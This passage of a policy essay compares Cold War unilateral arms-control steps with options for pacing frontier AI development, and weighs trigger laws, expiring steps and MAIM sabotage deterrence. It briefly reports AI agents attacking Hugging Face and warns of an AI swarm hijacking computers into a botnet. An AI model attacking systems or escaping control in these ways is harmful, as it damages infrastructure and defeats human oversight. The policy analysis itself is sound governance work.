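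A small step of restraint can be worth taking because the rival's response is evidence of whether it will hold back too. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Suppose the United States thinks China is only 50% likely to do so, and tries a small step. If a China willing to hold back would reciprocate 80% of the time, and a China intent on racing would reciprocate 20% of the time, then reciprocation raises the probability to 80%, and the United States should go further. But if reciprocating requires giving up so little that a China intent on racing would do it 60% of the time, reciprocation raises the probability only to 57%, which is not enough.

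So the safest exchanges are also the least informative. Osgood's series of growing steps is meant to solve this problem, since a cheater has to give up more with each response. It works only if each side can see whether the other did what it promised.

### The test moratorium

The Soviet Union moved first on nuclear testing, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Moscow gave up little by stopping then, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one.

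Lewis Strauss had wanted the hydrogen bomb to keep the United States ahead, and he opposed a halt to nuclear testing for the same reason. President Eisenhower told him that the Atomic Energy Commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe used the American lead as an argument for stopping. It expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958, and a test ban on both countries to preserve that lead.

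In August 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries rushed through some last tests, then stopped for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so within two days. Kennedy said in an address on 2 March 1962 that it had tested more than 40 weapons in two months, after many months of secret preparation. One was the largest bomb ever exploded. American analysts thought that Soviet leaders had probably decided to resume in late July, during a crisis over Berlin, according to the *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian. The analysts also thought that Moscow had earlier expected the United States to resume first and take the blame.

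The United States was able to resume underground testing within about two weeks, but it did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. During that time the Soviet Union learned things that the United States could not. Still, the analysts thought the tests were very unlikely to give the Soviet Union new usable weapons within the next few months, and *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961) expressed confidence in the size of the American stockpile. Judged by the breakout test, the moratorium was safe enough, though it gave the Soviet Union, which had planned to break it, a head start.

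Kennedy decided that the United States should not accept another uninspected moratorium. One reason, The Harvard Crimson reported, was that scientists could not be expected to keep preparing for tests that might never take place. This is a serious objection to any long pause, because in a free country the best scientists may leave for more interesting work if the government orders them to wait.

### The quarrel over inspections

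A permanent ban on all nuclear tests required a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In the early 1960s American officials wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to visit a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. They later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient, and Kennedy would have considered 6 or even 5. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev suggested 2 or 3. The two countries were very close on the number but had not agreed on how an inspection would work, and Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would be spies.

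The American position also rested partly on the Air Force's large overestimate of how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Data from underground tests in 1958 had seemed to show that explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts had thought. Soviet scientists disputed the figures, but the American work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light. American officials asked for 20 inspections a year to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies that they expected about 100. If they had expected 50, the same rule would have led them to ask for 10 inspections.

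Robert McNamara was willing to accept some risk of cheating because he thought a world in which everyone could test was more dangerous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, arguing in April 1963 that only an energetic test programme "in all environments" could keep American weapons superior. Burr and Montford's documents contain few attempts to compare these risks, although each side's conclusion depended on the comparison.

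### Kennedy's announcement

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy said at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. He added that the pledge was no substitute for a treaty but might help to achieve one. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Ten days after the speech, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

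The treaty banned tests that each country could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and it allowed underground tests. The United States had proposed this kind of limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev had rejected it until late spring 1963.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called these months "the Kennedy experiment" and treated them as a test of ideas like Osgood's. The test was badly controlled, because other things were also drawing the two sides together. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and wanted to isolate it. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had also been writing to each other in secret, and the speech announced that talks would take place in Moscow. The pledge probably helped improve the mood for talks that were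 already coming.

Kennedy's pledge to stop atmospheric testing also carried very little risk. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, could keep testing underground, and could resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union did. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy's administration had to meet their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring.

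The arms race carried on, and underground tests became routine, but Americans still benefited from cleaner air. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

China and France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy had wanted a test ban largely to hinder China's nuclear programme, which it failed to do. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France held 50. But waiting for China's signature would have meant many more years of fallout from American and Soviet tests, and China would have had its bomb anyway.

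The part that negotiators left out is still causing disputes. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that two American officials accused China in February 2026 of having conducted a nuclear test.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its work on germs to defence. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* still kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, and told officials to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject.

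The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the wind, and can infect the army that releases them. American nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that biological weapons might have deterred. Biological weapons are also cheap, so much poorer countries could have copied American improvements and used them against the United States.

The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons by 1973. Nixon had also backed a British proposal for a treaty, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and storing such weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

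The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of laboratories and factories. At its height the programme employed about 60,000 people, by common estimates, to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

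Anyone who distrusts unverified promises about AI can point to this case. It should also lower expectations of whistleblowers. No senior insider came forward between 1975, when the convention took effect, and 1989. At the 30% yearly chance of exposure used in the earlier example, the chance of that would be less than 1%, so 30% is evidently much too high for a police state.

Renouncing biological weapons probably did not leave the United States much worse off. American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox, but vaccines and detectors might have, and Nixon's decision allowed research on both. The United States could also still threaten nuclear retaliation, though in a war that would have left a president with a terrible choice between nuclear weapons and a weaker response. The country may also have lost some understanding of what biological weapons could do because it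 stopped designing them.

Giving up the weapons and relying on the Soviet signature were separate decisions. A government that took the treaty as proof of compliance had less reason to look for violations or prepare for an attack. The signature was almost no evidence of Soviet intentions, since a country that intended to cheat could sign as easily as one that did not.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that the renunciation also failed to convince Soviet officials that the United States had stopped. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that US intelligence may have encouraged their suspicion by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

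Cheating would be more worrying with AI. The United States gave up a weapon it hardly wanted, so Soviet cheating did not threaten its overall position. But a country that secretly continued training AI after its rival had stopped could gain in war, espionage and trade.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical (short-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons and remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He phoned Gorbachev beforehand, and eight days later Gorbachev phoned back with matching cuts, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Yeltsin renewed the pledge a few months later, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

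These promises are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, deeper cuts than any treaty has achieved. Speed was essential because both governments feared losing control of weapons scattered across a disintegrating country. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and a militant group in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some of the weapons. Negotiating a treaty could have taken too long, since the one on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July took nine years.

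Bush was mostly giving up what the United States no longer needed. The Joint Chiefs had drafted a bolder plan to eliminate all sea-based tactical weapons, but civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping some in storage. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that the initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, so Bush was not really moving first. As with the INF Treaty, it is hard to know how much would have happened under another Soviet leader.

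Doubts about whether Moscow would comply began at once. The Central Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that carrying out the pledges would destroy almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads, but expressed scepticism that Gorbachev could do it. Russia later said it had cut its stock by 75%. Neither country had declared how many weapons it started with, so outsiders could not check the figure. One unofficial estimate puts the Soviet total at almost 22,000 in 1991, in which case a 75% cut would have left about 5,000.

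The two countries also understood their commitments differently. Some of the naval weapons were to go into "central storage", which the United States took to mean storage far from the ships and submarines. Russia took it to mean any store run by a particular department of its defence ministry, including stores at naval bases. In 2004, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, although Sokov and Potter think it completed the cuts a few years later. In 2018, it described the initiatives as "fully relevant" again.

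Gorbachev had proposed turning the promises into a verifiable treaty, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. The United States has since had reason to regret this. In February 2026 a senior American official called Russia's larger number of tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia might have kept thousands more without the initiatives, but a treaty signed in the early 1990s could have let American inspectors count those that remained.

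### When is it safe to go first?

The American steps gave up little or were useful in themselves, so the United States stood to benefit even if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests reduced fallout, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons ended work on a poor weapon, and Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons removed arms that had become a liability.

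The cases differ most in how much each country could see of what the other was doing. The United States and the Soviet Union could both detect atmospheric nuclear tests, and neither held one after 1962. The United States could see some of the withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons but not the warheads in storage, and the result was large cuts followed by years of argument. It could see almost nothing of the Soviet germ laboratories, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

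Being able to reverse a decision to hold back limited the damage when a rival responded badly. The United States resumed underground nuclear testing two weeks after the moratorium collapsed. But reversing a decision does not recover the lost time, and Kennedy needed months longer to resume atmospheric tests.

These cases cannot prove that a step with all three features will succeed, because they are famous partly for the dramatic events that followed, and other first steps produced very little. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a tactical weapon, and the Soviet Union kept deploying its SS-20s. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and waited about 18 months, while the United States kept testing. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested that the United States and Russia each cut their long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration,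 and Moscow declined unless the talks also covered missile defence and conventional weapons. All three initiatives were fairly visible and reversible, but none produced a matching step. They also did no obvious harm to the country that took them.

### Which AI rules fit?

| American rule | Useful if China does nothing? | Can China see it? | Can the United States reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Yes | Yes, if the reports are public | Yes, with almost no time lost |
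| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Yes, if the wait is short | Partly | Yes, with days or weeks lost |
| Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches | Yes | No | Yes |
| Banning AI research done entirely by AI | Only if the danger is great enough | Barely | Yes, but not the lost progress |
| A long pause in training | Only if the danger is great enough | Yes, at large sites | Yes, but not the lost months |

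Disclosure and incident reporting are best suited to a state acting first, and short tests are next best. The United States could adopt all of these and lose very little if China never did the same. Human control of nuclear launches, which Biden and Xi have already affirmed, is worth having even though China cannot see it.

A long pause is harder to justify with these examples. The United States could lose one month of its lead and try again, but it could not lose six. People who think the next models could kill everyone may still want a long pause, but they have to argue from the danger, because no president in these cases gave up anything nearly as valuable as six months of that lead.

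Ferguson wants the United States to restrain itself and American companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. China could easily see whether the companies had stopped, and they could start again at any time. But the companies would lose a lot of revenue, and Chinese officials would know less about what they had built. If those officials assumed the worst, as Soviet officials did about American biological weapons, the restraint could make them more afraid.

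The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and kept developing the weapons, which suggests that the United States should judge China's response by its actions. Another Chinese statement that AI must remain under human control would be almost worthless as evidence of restraint, because China would make it whatever it intended. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing the weights of a model that had failed a test for dangerous abilities. Moonshot would lose customers, and foreigners could check that the weights had not appeared. That would justify greater restraint by the United States.

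## What can a country do besides regulating alone or waiting?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down, and within days the heads of several rival companies said they agreed. His plan falls between regulating alone and waiting, because Anthropic would take some steps immediately and others only when rivals joined.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

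By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make each model safe, and letting outsiders confirm that it is, while training continues. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about today's dangers from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

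1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some of this could break the law without government support.
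3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei described several possible agreements with China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most feasible would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and an even harder one would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. But AI research done by AI is among the hardest things to check, whereas the superpowers could count each other's missile launchers from space.

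In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but said Amodei had asserted more than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard also asked why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make all other national strengths irrelevant.

### Who agreed, and to what?

Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said the company did not need to wait for them. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, also endorsed the essay. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, but Trent dismissed the whole idea as a way to protect the market leaders. Agreeing that AI should slow down is much easier than agreeing on how much, and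 Altman's promise about evaluators would not by itself delay a model.

Many of their employees had already asked for something similar. According to IFP, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies called on the American government in July to prepare to manage the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

Antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release models more slowly, a court might see a cartel, even if both were sincerely worried about safety. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which a company would pause some of its research if its model failed a test for dangerous abilities. Other companies would pause too, and work would resume after an investigation. The paper called this promising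 but said developers would have to avoid violating antitrust law. The simplest solution is a law that requires every developer to pause, since the companies would then be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

Some critics think the companies should not get an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. Companies allowed to discuss release dates could also discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers. An exemption would be safer if it covered only named safety measures and if government lawyers attended the meetings.

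In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter post on Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) welcomed the warning about commercial pressure but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank, and that METR has no such power. This is a good reason to turn the first step into law, which Amodei also wants.

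### What has happened since?

Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering audits, internal controls and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord offers some support for Amodei's first step but very little for his second.

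Anthropic has gone further by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said that embedded evaluators had started work. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

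Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model in research on more capable models for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop.

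Häggström supposes, optimistically, that it would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level of ability. Under Anthropic's own limit, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks. Under the legal limit, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which could provide roughly the extra year Amodei wants. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

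### Would Anthropic stop if China did?

In a post on X on 6 December, Amodei said that the American industry should not pause by itself. He called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reported that he thought Anthropic should join a verifiable halt if the whole world agreed to one. He doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

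Amodei thought a slowdown without a treaty was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies while holding China back with chip controls, action against distillation and better security at AI labs. China would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party's power. In an optimistic scenario, this could give researchers another year or two.

Six days earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, would no longer apply if those states stopped too. His other main reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely, would still apply. He seems willing to accept a global halt but not enthusiastic about one.

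His position is more complete than most politicians' versions. He names China, asks for a verifiable halt, and says what democracies should do in the meantime. But he doesn't say what a company would have to stop doing or how anyone would check.

### Companies wait for each other too

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

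The company used the falling-behind argument, with OpenAI rather than China as the rival. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

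Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no moment that set off an alarm. A promise that applies only to the leader also lets every company avoid slowing down if each can believe that another is slightly ahead. Still, Anthropic postponed its next model in November without waiting for anyone, and six weeks is longer than OpenAI took to come close to Mythos Preview.

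OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 deals with a rival that releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own, but only if it:

- had rigorously confirmed what the rival had done;
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announced the change publicly;
- kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

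OpenAI reasoned that withholding a dangerous ability does less good when it is already widely available. Critics can reply that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. If every company adopted the same clause, one reckless developer could lower everybody's standards to just above its own.

But OpenAI's clause keeps safeguards in force until a rival misbehaves. That is a great advantage over the usual demand that China go first, which leaves a country without a rule in the meantime. A government could copy OpenAI by adopting a rule now and listing the Chinese actions that would suspend it.

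### What are the options for a country?

A government has at least six alternatives to imposing a heavy rule alone or waiting indefinitely. The table shows how each would fill the four blanks in the usual condition.

| Option | Who must commit? | To what? | How would anyone check? | What happens until then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that cost no lead | Nobody abroad | Nothing | No foreign check needed | The rules apply |
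| A law with a trigger | A rival named in the law | Terms written in the law | A named body reports by a deadline | Lighter rules apply |
| A step that expires | A rival | A matching step by a fixed date | Each country watches the other | The step applies until that date |
| Spending the lead | Nobody abroad | Nothing | The government measures the lead | Developers go slower until the lead reaches a minimum |
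| Chips and customers | Whoever wants them | Limits on using the chips or selling the models | Inspections and tests | Existing restrictions stay |
| Threatening sabotage | Any country close to superintelligence | Not to seize a decisive advantage | Mainly spying | Other AI development continues |

### Rules that cost no lead

The United States could adopt disclosure, incident reporting and short safety tests immediately, since they take very little time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP, proposes measures that should be worth having whether or not AI is about to automate AI research. They include making it possible to build data centres in America, using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress, and preparing ways to verify that the guidelines are followed. This combination might appeal to someone who mainly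 wants to stay ahead.

Such rules may be too weak, though. A published safety plan would not stop a company from building something it cannot control, and politicians might adopt the easy measures and then lose interest. But light rules are useful preparation even for people who want a long pause. An evaluator who already works inside OpenAI could help check a stricter rule later, while a government with no evaluators would have to start from nothing.

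### A law with a trigger

Congress could pass light and strict rules together, and have the strict ones take effect when China accepts stated terms. American law has allowed something similar for more than a century. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee and some other goods without duty, but required the president to impose duties on them if the exporting country treated American products unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld that provision in 1892.

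A European climate pledge shows how a conditional commitment can fail. The European Union committed itself to cutting emissions by 20% by 2020 regardless of what others did, and offered 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The unconditional target was a real achievement of this approach, but the EU never moved to the higher one. No rule defined which foreign cuts would be comparable, so no foreign government could trigger the offer by meeting a clear standard.

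For AI, a trigger clause could read like this:

1. An American developer must test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations for its ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and publish the results before release. This duty starts now, whatever other countries do.
2. An American developer may not release a model that fails those tests. This duty starts 90 days after CAISI finds that China has a binding rule against releasing such models or publishing their weights, and that no Chinese developer has released one for six months.
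3. CAISI checks by running the tests on released Chinese models. A Chinese testing body may do the same with released American models, under a limit on questions that is low enough to prevent distillation.
4. CAISI must publish its finding within 60 days of a Chinese request. If it misses the deadline, the condition counts as met.
5. If a Chinese developer breaks the rule and its government does not penalise it within 30 days, the duty in paragraph 2 stops until six months pass without another violation.
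6. Nothing China does about tariffs, Taiwan or other subjects affects these duties.

The numbers are illustrative, but Chinese officials could read this clause and know what to do. Six months without a violation would be much better evidence than a speech. Paragraph 4 matters because CAISI is part of the executive branch, so a president who disliked the law could otherwise stop CAISI from ever issuing a finding.

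The clause does not cover models that an army or a company keeps to itself, and CAISI would discover a violation only after the weights were public. Discovery at that point would be too late to contain a dangerous model, but it would still keep China from gaining much of a lead. Because Chinese companies publish more weights, China might also want something in return, such as supervised chip sales.

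There is also a danger that legislators will put every serious rule behind the trigger, even ones that would be worth adopting alone.

### A step that expires

The United States could instead act first for a limited time, as Osgood recommended. For example, it could require American companies to wait 60 days before using each new frontier model in AI research, and end the requirement after a year unless China had adopted something similar. Anthropic describes its own 14-day wait as an experiment, and a government could run a larger one.

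China might let the year run out, but its officials would know exactly what they were turning down. The United States would also know in advance the most it could lose. A company that released three frontier models in the year would wait a total of 180 days. The loss should be much smaller than that, because the company could keep training and use its older models for research. A cautious government could start with Anthropic's 14 days, for a total of only 42.

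Temporary laws do not always end on time. Congress let its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years, but it repeatedly renewed temporary surveillance powers it had adopted in 2001. Companies might reasonably fear that a one-year wait would become permanent. The law could reduce that risk by requiring a new vote for any extension. Companies might also delay important work until the rule was due to end and then rush it, which would defeat the purpose. Letting the limit relax in stages could make this less likely.

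### Spending the lead

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety without its rival's cooperation. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to save the lead for a critical moment, but a government could start using it now. mtslive's *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could set the pace of AI development alone, because it is the only country able to produce a frontier model. On that view, the United States needs China's cooperation only if China would otherwise overtake it.

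A little arithmetic shows how far this could go:

months gained for safety = months of lead spent + months by which China is delayed

Suppose the American lead is eight months and the government wants to keep four of them. That leaves four to use, so to gain a year it would have to delay China by eight months. This may be possible if The Economist is right that the delay could reach a year. But even using the whole lead and delaying China by a full year would gain only 20 months. So the United States might get the first of Amodei's extra years by itself, but would probably need Chinese restraint to get the second.

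The government may misjudge the lead. Chinese companies could be hiding a stronger model, and an American delay might give them time to distil the latest American one. A larger reserve reduces this risk. The government could also slow down in stages, measure the gap after each one, and stop when the lead fell to the minimum. It would still have to make sure companies used the time for safety, for instance by having embedded evaluators confirm that researchers had moved to safety work.

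### Chips and customers

In return for limits on AI, the United States could offer China the supervised chip sales that Baker and colleagues suggested. If such sales increased China's computing power by a quarter, America's advantage would fall from about ten to one to eight to one. By the formula used earlier for training costs, that would shorten an eight-month lead by about 24 days, which might be worth accepting if China kept to the limits.

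Anthropic wants tighter export controls instead, and warns that it would be "no solace" to have lost to an authoritarian state that had used American compute. In his second essay, Amodei also wants to seek cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls may well protect the lead, but the United States cannot use them to persuade China to accept a limit unless it is willing to loosen them, as NATO was willing to cancel the missiles it bargained with.

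Supporters of strict controls can reply that nobody can take back a chip after China breaks its promise. The United States could instead rent out computing power in data centres outside China and cut off the service after a violation. Chinese companies would be reluctant to depend on it, especially after the American government's order led Anthropic to cut off its customers in June. But they already use American chips in Southeast Asia, so some might accept such an arrangement.

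A government can also set conditions for access to its market. The United States could require any model that businesses offer in America, including Chinese ones, to pass the same tests. This would stop a careless foreign company from undercutting American ones at home, without requiring a treaty. The rule would do little to stop a criminal who downloads the weights, but large cloud companies and employers would probably obey it. If Europe, Japan and other big markets adopted the same tests, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to meet them.

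### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much harsher approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country came close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than risk losing. A rival could start with spying and secret interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that countries are already vulnerable in this way, so governments should make the standoff more stable.

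If MAIM works, it weakens the falling-behind argument. China could not use a short American delay to seize control of the world, because the United States could stop the Chinese project before it succeeded. The United States would therefore lose less by adopting a safety rule. China could also stop an American project, so racing ahead would be a less reliable way to gain a permanent advantage.

But a government would have to find the project, recognise how advanced it was, and damage it in time. An AI system that improves itself might look like any other system in an ordinary data centre, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Officials might act too late if they waited for certainty, but acting on a suspicion might start a war with a nuclear power over a system they had misjudged. The threat would also do nothing about harm from models that fall short of superintelligence.

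Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer partial answers. Governments could explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see more of what happens there. Those measures would help, but each country would still need to know which projects its rival would attack. To settle that, the two governments would have to discuss how powerful an AI either could safely build, which is much the same negotiation a treaty would require.
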